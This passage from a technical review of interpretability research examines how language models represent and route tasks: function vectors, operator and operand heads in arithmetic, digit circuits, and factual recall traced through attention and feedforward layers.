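*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether function vectors represent only the task, in which case the vector for antonyms would be the same in any prompt format. The study used seven tasks in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. In four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, function vectors for the same task were nearly at right angles when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions.

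The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs stay stable. For each head, they calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts, and correlated these values with a table that has a 1 where two prompts share a task and a 0 elsewhere. A head scores highly if, for example, its outputs on antonym prompts are similar across all three formats.

These heads were in similar layers to the function-vector heads but were mostly different. In every model, the top five of each kind had no heads in common, and the top 20 had at most four in common. Patching from one format into another still identified the function-vector heads.

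A vector built from the stable heads also behaved differently. In one test on Llama 3.1 70B, the prompt mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with `salty`. The model favoured a French translation and gave `sweet` a probability of only 2 per cent. The researchers added antonym vectors from each format:

| Format that supplied the vector | Main effect of the function vector | Effect of the stable heads' vector on `sweet` |
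|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | `sweet` rises by 56 points | rises by 49 points |
| French word pairs | The beginnings of French words rise | rises by 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket rises by 53 points | rises by 35 points |

The function vector thus seems to specify something like "give a French antonym" or "open a bracket", which mixes the task with the form of the answer. The vector from the stable heads is closer to representing the task alone, but it usually had a smaller effect when the formats matched, and almost none without demonstrations. Choosing the heads that best represent the task therefore gives a different set from choosing those with the largest causal effect.

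Todd and colleagues found that function vectors transfer well to 20 other templates. Those templates changed the words and symbols around the example pairs, which is a smaller change than switching to multiple choice.

Which heads count as important also depends on whether researchers test them individually or together. Causal mediation replaces one head at a time and can miss heads that compensate for each other. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead multiplied the output of every head by a gate between 0 and 1 and fitted all the gates at once. They fitted the gates twice, once with slight pressure to open and once with slight pressure to close. A head whose gate stays open under pressure to close helps with the task.

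On a set of syntax problems, between 68 and 73 per cent of heads in each of four Llama models helped in at least one of ten fits, but no more than 1.5 per cent helped in all ten. Many different groups of heads can evidently solve these problems, so a list of the top ten heads is only one description of the mechanism. Nam and colleagues also found that following a written instruction and learning from examples depend on separable groups of heads, and that they could suppress one ability without disrupting the other. Findings about prompts with examples may therefore not hold when a prompt states the task in words. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the extraction of function vectors to such prompts.

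### How single examples add up

A function vector comes from several demonstrations, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that a task vector is a linear combination of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a version of this idea, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. For each demonstration, they restricted the attention of the last position to that demonstration and the query, and recorded the resulting function vector $v_i$. They then approximated the full vector as a weighted sum:

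$$v_{\mathrm{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights depended only on a demonstration's position in the prompt and were the same for all prompts in a batch. The sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the actual vector. Inserting the sum into prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the actual vector's effect.

Some additivity is expected because a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. But in earlier layers, information can pass from each demonstration to later ones, which could have made their contributions inseparable. The result resembles what was found in the small network for Markov chains, where attention averaged evidence from pairs of states.

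The contrast between a head's usual behaviour and its behaviour on a particular prompt also offers a cheaper way to find the relevant heads. Causal mediation in GPT-J takes 448 patched runs for every shuffled prompt, one for each head. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, instead predicted the output of each head from its average attention between types of token, and measured the deviation:

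$$r = z - \hat z$$

Here $z$ is what the head adds to the stream and $\hat z$ is the prediction. If the prediction is (1, 0) and the head adds (1, 2) on antonym prompts, the deviation is (0, 2). Adler and colleagues chose the heads with large deviations and used those deviations as function vectors. Transfer accuracy was comparable to that of causal mediation, and selecting the heads took only a single forward pass.

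A large deviation shows only that a head is responding to something specific in the context. Heads that track position or content also ranked highly, so researchers still need to insert the vector and observe the model's behaviour before they can say that the vector carries a task.

### A limit with negation

Most of the tasks in these studies transform one word into another. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tried two tasks that require some analysis of a sentence, namely finding a negation cue and finding its scope. In "I do not call customer service often", the cue is "not" and its scope is "call customer service often". The researchers extracted vectors for each task and added them to GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, with no demonstrations in the prompt.

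The vectors restored about 90 per cent of GPT-J's performance on the cue and 80 per cent of Qwen3-4B's. They restored 0 to 50 per cent of performance on the scope, depending on the model and the output format.

The success with cues is less impressive than it looks because the sentences contained only three, "not", "no" and "n't". A vector that favoured these tokens could score well without making the model search the sentence. A simple baseline scored 64.7 per cent, about the same as GPT-J (62.0) and Qwen3-4B (64.3) with ten demonstrations.

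The scope is different in every sentence, so a vector for finding it has to trigger an operation on the input. The weak results for scope might mean that no compact vector represents this operation, or the models may not have inferred the task. When asked for only the last word of the scope, GPT-J was right 24.5 per cent of the time after ten demonstrations, while a simple baseline reached 56.9 per cent. Yanaka and Yamamoto counted only sentences that the model had answered correctly with demonstrations, but some of those answers could have been lucky guesses.

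### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to split task vectors in Gemma-1 2B into features. Direct decomposition gave more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. The researchers therefore adjusted the feature weights to use as few features as possible while ensuring that the reconstructed vector still made the model perform the task. Across several models, this removed 50 to 80 per cent of the active features without reducing the vector's effect.

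They found two groups of features that matter for the task:

| | Task-detecting features | Task-executing features |
|---|---|---|
| Where they are active | On the outputs of demonstrations (97% of total activation) | On the arrows (90%) |
| Best layer for steering | 11 | 12 |
| What they respond to | A task that the text has just completed | A task that the text is about to complete |

In `fast → slow, big →`, an antonym detector would become active at `slow` and an antonym executor at the second arrow. These features also respond to ordinary text. In "hot and cold", the executor is active at "and", just before the antonym appears. Adding a single executor feature to a prompt without demonstrations usually improved performance on one task or a few closely related ones. Translation tasks shared a general feature but also needed one for the specific language.

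Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the detecting features to test whether they drive the executing features. The executing features became much weaker for most tasks. The exceptions were naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. The connections between the two groups ran through both attention and feedforward layers.

This complicates the first half of the routing claim. Attention has to carry the evidence from `slow` to the arrow, but feedforward layers help turn that evidence into the signal that makes the model perform the task. In the Markov-chain network, too, a feedforward layer had to prepare the evidence before attention collected it.

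The experiments do not fully support the name "task-executing". These features signal that the model should produce an antonym, and adding them makes it do so, but the step that turns `big` into `small` happens later or elsewhere, and the extracted circuits do not isolate it. With 500 features in layers 10 to 17, a circuit recovered on average 60 per cent of the difference in performance between the full model and one without any of the features. The circuits are incomplete but specific to their tasks, since removing a task's most important features mostly impaired that task and closely related ones.

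For antonyms, attention itself is a candidate for the missing step. The post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* examines the matrices that determine what a head copies, and reports heads in models of various sizes that map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". A linear map can do this. If `hot` is (1, 1) and `cold` is (1, −1), where the second number stands for polarity, the matrix

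$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns each into the other. A head with such a matrix only has to attend to the query to write its antonym into the stream. If a function vector increased that attention, heads would both select the task and carry out its main step. The nonlinearity would come from the attention weights, as in the earlier example where a single head handled both the identity and the swap.

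Feedforward updates turn a country into its capital in some factual questions, but because antonym heads exist, one can't assume that feedforward layers execute every task. None of these studies shows that function vectors act through antonym heads.

### Swapping the operation, the operand and the language

Some prompts name the operation in words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, completes a request for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Here "opposite" acts like a task token and "small" like a data token, and the language of the prompt is a third variable.

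The researchers built attribution graphs, which connect a model's features into a chain of steps from the prompt to the answer. They used these graphs to find separate groups of features for the operation, the operand and the language, and then replaced one group at a time:

| What they replaced | Replacement | Answer if the parts are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Synonym instead of antonym | A word such as "little" |
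| Operand | "Hot" instead of "small" | "Cold" |
| Language | Another language | The word for "large" in that language |

All three kinds of swap worked. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that features specific to one language were often near the input and the output, and that more abstract features shared by several languages were often in the middle layers.

These swaps show more than inserting a function vector into a neutral prompt does, because they change one part of a computation and leave the others in place. The answer then depends on both the new operation and the old operand. If the inserted vector simply contained a finished answer, the output would not depend on the old operand.

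The synonym swap required about four times the activation, and this threshold was similar in each language. That similarity supports the idea that the languages share the same features. But the high threshold weakens the case that these features control the operation at their normal strength. The model may have other features for "opposite" that the swap had to overcome.

The result also seems to conflict with the finding of Opiełka and colleagues that function vectors mixed the task with the language of the answer. But the two studies examined different models and different objects. A function vector is the sum of everything a few heads send to the last position, so it can include both antonym features shared across languages and separate features for French.

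### Why a graph with fixed attention is incomplete

The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the test of detecting features in Gemma both keep the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run, so neither can explain why a head attended to a particular position. Fixing the weights makes a head's output a linear function of the features at the source positions, so one can calculate exactly how much each feature contributes through that head. An attribution graph can show, for example, that information about "opposite" moved to the last position, but not why the head attended to "opposite".

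Suppose a head at the final arrow can attend to `slow` or a start marker, with match scores of 2 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the score for `slow` comes entirely from a detecting feature there, removing that feature in a normal run would reduce the score to 0 and the weight to 0.5. Everything else the head copies from `slow` would shrink by more than 40 per cent. With fixed attention, the weight stays at 0.88, and the analysis measures only the loss of what the head copied from the feature itself.

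A feature at the arrow could also affect only the head's query, making the head attend to completed examples. A graph with fixed attention would then attribute none of that head's output to the feature, even if the model could not do the task without it. This matters especially for the routing claim, which is partly about how attention selects.

To explain the choice, one has to take apart the match score. If the vectors at the two positions are sums of features, $x_i = \sum_a f_a d_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b g_b e_b$, where $f_a$ and $g_b$ are the activations and $d_a$ and $e_b$ the directions, the score becomes

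$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\, \frac{(W_Q d_a) \cdot (W_K e_b)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at the attending position and one at a position it might attend to. A large term for "needs a task" at the arrow and "antonym completed" at `slow` would explain why the arrow attends to `slow`. Because the softmax normalizes scores across positions, a full explanation also has to include the scores of the other positions.

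Wang and colleagues used an intervention to test how function-vector heads select the demonstrations they attend to. In their prompts, two-thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous, meaning that they fitted more than one task. In a capitalisation task, for example, `Paris → Paris` also fits copying, while `dog → Dog` does not. The heads attended more to the unambiguous demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the keys of the ambiguous demonstrations with keys from unambiguous ones and left the last token's query unchanged, this preference disappeared, and attention again depended mostly on position.

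They then asked whether demonstrations improve the function vector by changing where the heads look or what they copy. For comparison, they ran the model with attention between demonstrations blocked, so that no demonstration could absorb information from another. They took the queries and keys from either the blocked or the normal run, and independently did the same for the values. If $F$ is the accuracy of the resulting function vector and 1 stands for the normal run, the effect of better routing alone is

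$$F(1, 0) - F(0, 0)$$

where the first number refers to queries and keys and the second to values. Changes in the queries and keys gave the most consistent improvements, especially on ambiguous prompts, while the effect of the values varied more. In these models, then, attention weighs the evidence for a task as well as transporting it. The experiment exchanged whole queries and keys, so it does not identify the features that make an unambiguous example attractive.

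## The operator in arithmetic prompts

In the prompt `226 − 68 =`, the minus sign is a task token and the two numbers are data tokens. The operators `+`, `−`, `×` and `÷` are very common in ordinary text, so researchers can use arithmetic to test the routing claim on task tokens that no experimenter designed. They also know exactly which token specifies the task, unlike in prompts with demonstrations, and they can change that token without changing the numbers.

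### Following the numbers to the last position

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) asked GPT-J and three other models questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?", each preceded by two solved examples of the same operation. They ran a model on two questions that differed only in the numbers, stored the output of every attention and feedforward layer in one run, and patched these outputs into the other run one at a time.

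Let $r$ be the answer to the question that supplied the patch and $r'$ the answer to the question that received it. If $P$ and $P^*$ are the model's probabilities before and after the patch, the indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac12\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

For example, if the patch raises the probability of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers that of $r'$ from 0.6 to 0.3, the effect is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

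In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the effect was large in the first feedforward layer at the positions of the numbers. At the last position, it was large in attention layers 11 to 18 and in the feedforward layers around layer 20.

These effects alone don't show whether a layer supplies the numbers or the answer. Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A layer that supplies only the answer should now have little effect. A layer that supplies the numbers should still disturb the calculation, because a partial patch can mix 25 with 18. The effect of the attention layers changed little, but that of the late feedforward layers collapsed. The table shows how much of the total feedforward effect, on a logarithmic scale, came from the second half of the layers at the last position:

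| Model | Different answers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |

The late feedforward layers do more than help the model output a number. When GPT-J only had to find a number in the prompt ("Paul has 5 apples and 3 pens. How many pens does Paul have?"), their share was 8.7 per cent.

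To trace the operator, Stolfo and colleagues kept the numbers fixed and changed "sum" to "product". The effects appeared in early feedforward layers at the operator word, then at the last position in much the same layers as when the numbers changed. The late feedforward layers there accounted for 31.4 per cent of the effect. This evidence is weaker than that for the numbers, because changing the operator almost always changes the answer. The same-answer control would work only in a few cases, such as 2 + 2 and 2 × 2. A patch from an attention layer might therefore have carried either the operator or something closer to the answer. The solved examples also indicated the operation, so the model did not have to rely on the operator word alone.

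### Operand heads and operator heads

Stolfo and colleagues patched whole attention layers. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, examined individual heads, mainly in LLaMA2-7B. They paired prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with versions without an operation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to". They then replaced one head's output with its output on the second version, kept the other heads at their original outputs, and measured the change in the correct answer's score.

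Fewer than 5 per cent of the model's 1,024 heads had a noticeable effect on the score. Patching head 22 in layer 12, for example, lowered it by 14 per cent. The feedforward layers had almost no effect before layer 17 and a much larger effect after it.

Zhang and colleagues then sorted the important heads by their attention patterns. Head 22 in layer 12 and head 11 in layer 13 attended mainly to the numbers, while head 8 in layer 11 and head 2 in layer 14 attended mainly to symbols and words for the operation. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the important heads with averages from the prompts without an operation, accuracy fell by around 70 per cent. Removing random heads changed it by no more than about 2 per cent. With the important heads' outputs replaced, the model continued "The war lasted 5 years from 1723 to 172" with `3` instead of `8`, but its score on a humanities test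 barely changed.

This knockout removed both kinds of head together. It confirms that the group matters, but the label "operator head" is still based on attention patterns. A more specific test would replace only the operator heads' outputs with those from a subtraction prompt and check whether the model then subtracts.

Both versions of the comparison prompts contain 42 and 34, yet patching the operand heads changed the score, so the output of these heads must depend on the operation. If a head only copied the numbers, it would add the same vector in both versions, and patching it would change nothing. The operand heads may attend less to the numbers when there is nothing to calculate, or the vector at the position of 34 may already contain information about "plus".

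### Heads that each copy one token

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested what such heads copy. They studied Llama3-8B on bare prompts like `226 − 68 =`, in which each number is a single token and only the operator indicates the task. By patching single components, they found a circuit of all the feedforward layers and a few attention heads. When they replaced everything else with averages, the circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance, by a measure based on the correct answer's score. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20.

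Three of these heads belong to the circuits for all four operations:

| Head | Token it attends to |
|---|---|
| Layer 2, head 2 | Operator |
| Layer 15, head 13 | Second number |
| Layer 16, head 21 | First number |

The remaining heads vary with the operation. For example, head 12 in layer 14 belongs to every circuit except the one for division, and head 3 in layer 5 belongs only to the one for addition. The operator reaches the last position long before the numbers do, so it could influence which later heads become active there, though the experiments neither confirm nor rule this out.

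By layer 15, the vector at the position of `68` could contain much more than the number, because earlier heads can bring in `226` and the minus sign. For each of the three general heads, Nikankin and colleagues therefore blocked all earlier attention into the position from which the head reads. This did not affect the circuit's performance, so the circuit needs nothing from these copies except the token itself. (For the first number the test is trivial, because no other part of the sum comes before it.)

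The minus sign comes before `68`, so its vector cannot contain the answer. A head that reads only from that position can carry the name of the operation but not the result, which resolves the ambiguity about the operator in the earlier patching experiment.

Nikankin and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the answer. The probes succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards. They concluded that the feedforward layers from that point on produce the answer. This is clearest for addition and subtraction, because the circuits for division and multiplication also include attention heads as late as layers 18 and 22.

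### One subtraction, several rough rules

In the late feedforward layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to preserve most of the performance on a given operation. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation of each of these neurons against the two numbers and found that many follow a simple rule, which they call a heuristic. One neuron in layer 24 activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers.

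Given the prompt `226 − 68 =`, the first feedforward layer adds a description of each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8. Attention copies the numbers to the last position, where later neurons respond to one or both of them. A neuron that responds only to an even first number often adds a feature for later layers to use. Neurons that respond to both numbers can directly make particular answers more likely.

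In a simplified version with three such rules, each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it:

| Rule | 157 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The result ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The tens digit of the result is 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Together, the rules give 158 the highest score, though no single rule identifies it. A neuron can apply such a rule without the full answer. For example, the last digits 6 and 8 are enough to show that the difference ends in 8. With a plus sign, the same digits would give a 4, so this rule must depend on the operator. Rules about remainders resemble the wave-like neurons in small networks for modular addition, but here they are only one of several types.

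Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one rule. For a rule that covers k prompts, they took the k prompts that activated a neuron most strongly and counted a match if the rule applied to at least 60 per cent of them. That standard is lenient for broad rules. For example, the first number is even in about half of all prompts, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would reach about 50 per cent by chance.

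The ablations are more convincing. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and usually had a smaller effect on other prompts. The researchers also selected neurons whose rules applied to each sum. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the selected neurons per layer left almost no correct answers.

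In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect sums, the incorrect ones had more neurons whose rules applied, on average, but those neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer's score. The model's mistakes therefore do not seem to come from a shortage of rules. Some neurons may not activate when their rule applies, or may raise the correct answer's score too little.

These results confirm that attention fetches the operator and the numbers, and that feedforward layers do most of the computation that produces the answer. But subtraction in Llama3-8B depends on many partial rules across 16 layers, each contributing only a little to the answer, which does not fit the idea that the model computes a function in one place.

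The operations also share many neurons. For an average pair of operations, the neurons important to both made up 54 per cent of those important to either. Nikankin and colleagues describe roughly 45 per cent of each operation's neurons as unique to it, but two sets of 3,200 neurons with this overlap have about 2,240 in common, which leaves only 30 per cent of each set unshared. Much of the operator's effect may therefore come from changing how shared neurons respond.

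### Separate circuits for digits

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found more order among these neurons. They used sums of three-digit numbers with no carrying, so that each digit of the answer depends on only two digits of the input. For each neuron, they calculated how well its activation distinguished between pairs of digits in the units, tens or hundreds position. They then patched only the neurons that scored highly for one position.

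For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Patching the units neurons from the second sum into the first should give 573, and patching the hundreds neurons should give 778. The table shows how often the answer to an addition changed in exactly the intended way:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

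The hundreds patch in Llama 3 8B was quite selective. It raised the probability of the intended answer by 46 percentage points, while no other combination of old and new digits gained more than about 5. The units patch was less selective, because an answer that also had the donor's tens digit gained more than 10 points. Baeumel and colleagues tried seven selection thresholds and report the best one for each circuit, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. The circuits are also large, and together they contain an average of about 60 per cent of a layer's neurons in Llama 3 8B. Even so, a patch that only disrupted the calculation would be unlikely to change one chosen digit and leave the other two intact.

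Each of these numbers is a single token for these models, so the prompt's format does not explain why they process the digits separately. The separation is also incomplete, because a carry from one position changes the next. When the researchers patched the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578, the model favoured 572 over 582. The patch changed the last digit but mostly did not add the carry to the tens, so other components probably handle carrying.

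Some of the rough rules may belong to these digit circuits. A neuron for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit, and one for even results was in the units circuit. This comparison was exploratory and covered only the 20 highest-scoring neurons per circuit in each layer. A rule for results between 150 and 180 is harder to assign to one circuit, because it restricts both the hundreds and tens digits. It is closer to what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one path estimates the size of a sum and another determines its last digit.

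Addition and subtraction shared fewer neurons here than in the earlier comparison. Among the top 100 neurons per layer, the average overlap was 19 per cent for units, 9 per cent for tens and 20 per cent for hundreds, compared with less than 1 per cent expected by chance. The two studies chose neurons differently, so the results need not conflict. A neuron can affect both operations but distinguish pairs of digits well in only one.

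In Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues traced the arrival of the second number to attention layer 15 and that of the first to layer 16. The two heads that Nikankin and colleagues identified are in the same layers.

### An operand missing from the readout

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) gave the 44-layer model GPT-NeoX-20B prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =" and applied the unembedding readout at the last position after every attention and feedforward layer. The first number was the top token after at least one attention layer in 49 per cent of prompts, and the second in 45 per cent. In 64 per cent of cases, only one of the two ever appeared. The researchers conjecture that the model treats this number as the argument of a function and represents the other only implicitly, gradually transforming it into the result.

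The other number can't be entirely absent, because the answer depends on both. If the 64 per cent refers to all prompts, the figures imply that both numbers appeared in about 15 per cent of prompts and neither in about 21 per cent. The model does well on these sums, so the readout must often miss numbers that the model uses. A number may be stored in another format, or it may score just below another token.

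In the readout after attention, `+` did not reliably become the top token until layer 37, where its average probability was 0.99. But when Baeumel and colleagues replaced layer 14's attention output with that from the same prompt with a minus sign, the probability of the correct answer fell by more than 30 per cent. Attention had therefore delivered information about the operator 23 layers before the readout showed it. From these interventions, the researchers concluded that attention layers 12 to 19 bring the inputs to the last position, whereas the numbers appeared in the readout at about layer 21 on average.

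The missing number is therefore more likely to be unreadable than absent. Training a probe for each number at the last position could test this. The idea of one explicit and one implicit operand also doesn't match the circuit in Llama3-8B, which has a separate head for each number. GPT-NeoX-20B may work differently, though.

Baeumel and colleagues tried to support their explanation with sums of three numbers, which the model got right at most 12 per cent of the time. In 62 per cent of these prompts, the readout showed no more than one number, which they regard as too little information to answer correctly. However, the same readout fails to show numbers in sums that the model can solve, so it cannot establish that missing information caused the errors.

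### Small models trained on both operations

The operator is easier to follow through every step in models trained only on arithmetic. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers, 23 of which learned both addition and subtraction. The models read and write one digit at a time from left to right, and begin the answer with its sign, as in `325-329=-004`.

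From the trained models, the researchers derived an algorithm that has three candidates for each digit of the answer. Leaving aside carrying and borrowing, the candidates for a pair of digits $D$ and $D'$ are as follows:

| Operator | Sign of the answer | Candidate | Result for 6 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | `+` | $(D + D') \bmod 10$ | 9 |
| `-` | `+` | $(D - D') \bmod 10$ | 3 |
| `-` | `-` | $(D' - D) \bmod 10$ | 7 |

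In a subtraction, the right candidate depends on both the operator and which number is larger. The model computes which is larger by the time it reaches the equals sign and expresses the result in the sign of the answer. Later positions attend to this sign, so it acts as a second task token, generated by the model. For 325 − 329, the model writes `-` and then the reversed digit differences 3 − 3, 2 − 2 and 9 − 5, which give 004.

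Quirke and colleagues searched each model for components that perform the steps of the algorithm. A candidate had to attend to the right tokens, occupy a position where its output could be useful, and cause the predicted errors when they ablated it. The search found a component for every required step in all 27 accurate models that could add, some of which could also subtract. In the models that could do both, these included one component that attends to the operator and another that attends to the sign. The ablation makes this stronger evidence than an attention map alone, but it is weaker than swapping the operator's contribution and showing that the model switches from adding to subtracting.

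They also tested whether the components they had found were enough, by keeping only these and replacing the rest with averages. In two models that performed both operations, this preserved 89 and 92 per cent of the original accuracy on addition. A random set of the same size preserved none. Subtraction was much less complete:

| Model | Subtraction with a positive answer | Subtraction with a negative answer |
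|---|---|---|
| 6 digits | about 50% | about 37% |
| 8 digits | 19% | 66% |

The researchers describe this shortfall as specific to these models and report that further analysis closed it.

Patching gave the clearest evidence about carrying, which was examined in four models. Changing only the carry that decides a digit changed exactly that digit of the answer. Control patches that left the carry the same had no such effect.

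Many components served both addition and subtraction. Quirke and colleagues initialized 14 of the mixed models with the weights of a model that could already add, then trained them mostly on subtraction. Most of these models learned both operations quickly, but repeatedly resetting the copied weights reduced accuracy. Models trained from scratch on both operations also developed shared components, so copying alone doesn't explain the sharing.

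According to Quirke and colleagues, some of these components compute several of the candidate results in parallel. These networks may compute both the sum and the differences of two digits, then use the operator and the sign to choose among them. That would reverse the order in the routing claim, in which the model selects a function and then computes it. Patching the operator's contribution into successively later layers could test this. If the model has already computed the candidates, a late patch should still turn a difference into a sum.

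## The relation in factual questions

In the prompt `The capital of France is`, "capital of" plays the role of the minus sign in a subtraction, and "France" plays the role of the numbers. Researchers call "capital of" the relation, "France" the subject and "Paris" the attribute. A model can work out 226 − 68 from its parts, but it can't derive "Paris" from the word "France", so it must have stored that connection in its weights during training. According to the routing claim, the feedforward layers store such connections and attention picks out the relation.

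A feedforward layer at the subject's position can apply the requested relation only if the relation comes before the subject. In `France has its capital in the city of`, the vector at "France" is the same whatever relation follows, because no position can draw on later tokens. The layer can therefore retrieve only facts about France in general, and a later step must choose among them. In `The capital of France is`, the relation comes first, so the layer could retrieve the capital alone.

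### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the internal vectors that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and store all the internal vectors.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer, "Seattle".
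3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the stored vectors and let the remaining layers compute as usual.

The effect of the restored vector is how much it raises the probability of "Seattle" above its value in the noisy run. Todd and colleagues later used the same kind of measure for attention heads.

The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the outputs of feedforward layers at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. At the last token of the prompt, attention was more important.

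They also tested whether the information has to pass through feedforward layers by restoring a vector at the subject while holding the feedforward outputs there at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values produced no such contrast. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, and found the largest gap between feedforward and attention in layers 3 to 10.

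From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that feedforward layers in the middle of the network recognise the subject and add its stored properties to the residual stream. They proposed that attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the last position.

The evidence concerns the subject, not the relation, because the noise leaves the words "is in downtown" intact. A component that responds only to those words has the same output in all three runs, so restoring it changes nothing. Tracing how the model selects the relation would require changing the relation instead, for example by replacing "capital" with "language".

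### Enriching the subject, then extracting the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information reaches the last position. They studied the same 48-layer GPT-2 model and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They describe recall as a three-step process.

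In the first step, feedforward layers add information about the subject to the vector at its last token. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding readout to this vector and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. Switching off ten consecutive early feedforward layers at that position reduced this share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

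In the second step, the relation reaches the last position. The researchers showed this by stopping the last position from attending to chosen words. They set the match scores to −∞, which makes the attention weights zero, in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60 per cent. The words outside the subject mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, even when the word order changed.

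In the third step, attention heads extract the requested attribute. Geva and colleagues applied the readout separately to the output of every layer at the last position. They counted an extraction when the top token was the model's eventual answer:

| Output examined in GPT-2 | Prompts with at least one extraction |
|---|---|
| Attention, no restriction | 68.2% |
| Attention, only to the last subject token and the last position | 44.4% |
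| Attention, only to positions outside the subject | 30.2% |
| Attention, only to the subject | 31.5% |
| Feedforward layers | 31.3% |

On this account, feedforward layers retrieve many facts about the subject before attention uses the relation to choose one of them. The small arithmetic networks of Quirke and colleagues may work in a similar order, if they compute several candidate digits and then choose among them.

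On this account, attention does part of the work that the routing claim attributes to feedforward layers, but how much is less certain. When a head extracted the answer, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the readout of the subject's vector, so Geva and colleagues conclude that the head does more than pass on the most prominent token. However, the subject's vector might already contain "capital: Paris" in a format that the readout doesn't detect, and the head might only translate it.

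The heads' weights provide stronger evidence. For 30.2 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose matrix, applied to the embedding of a subject token, puts the answer among the ten highest-scoring tokens. In these cases the head's weights contain the association, because the embedding has not passed through any feedforward layer.

### Relations in the weights of attention heads

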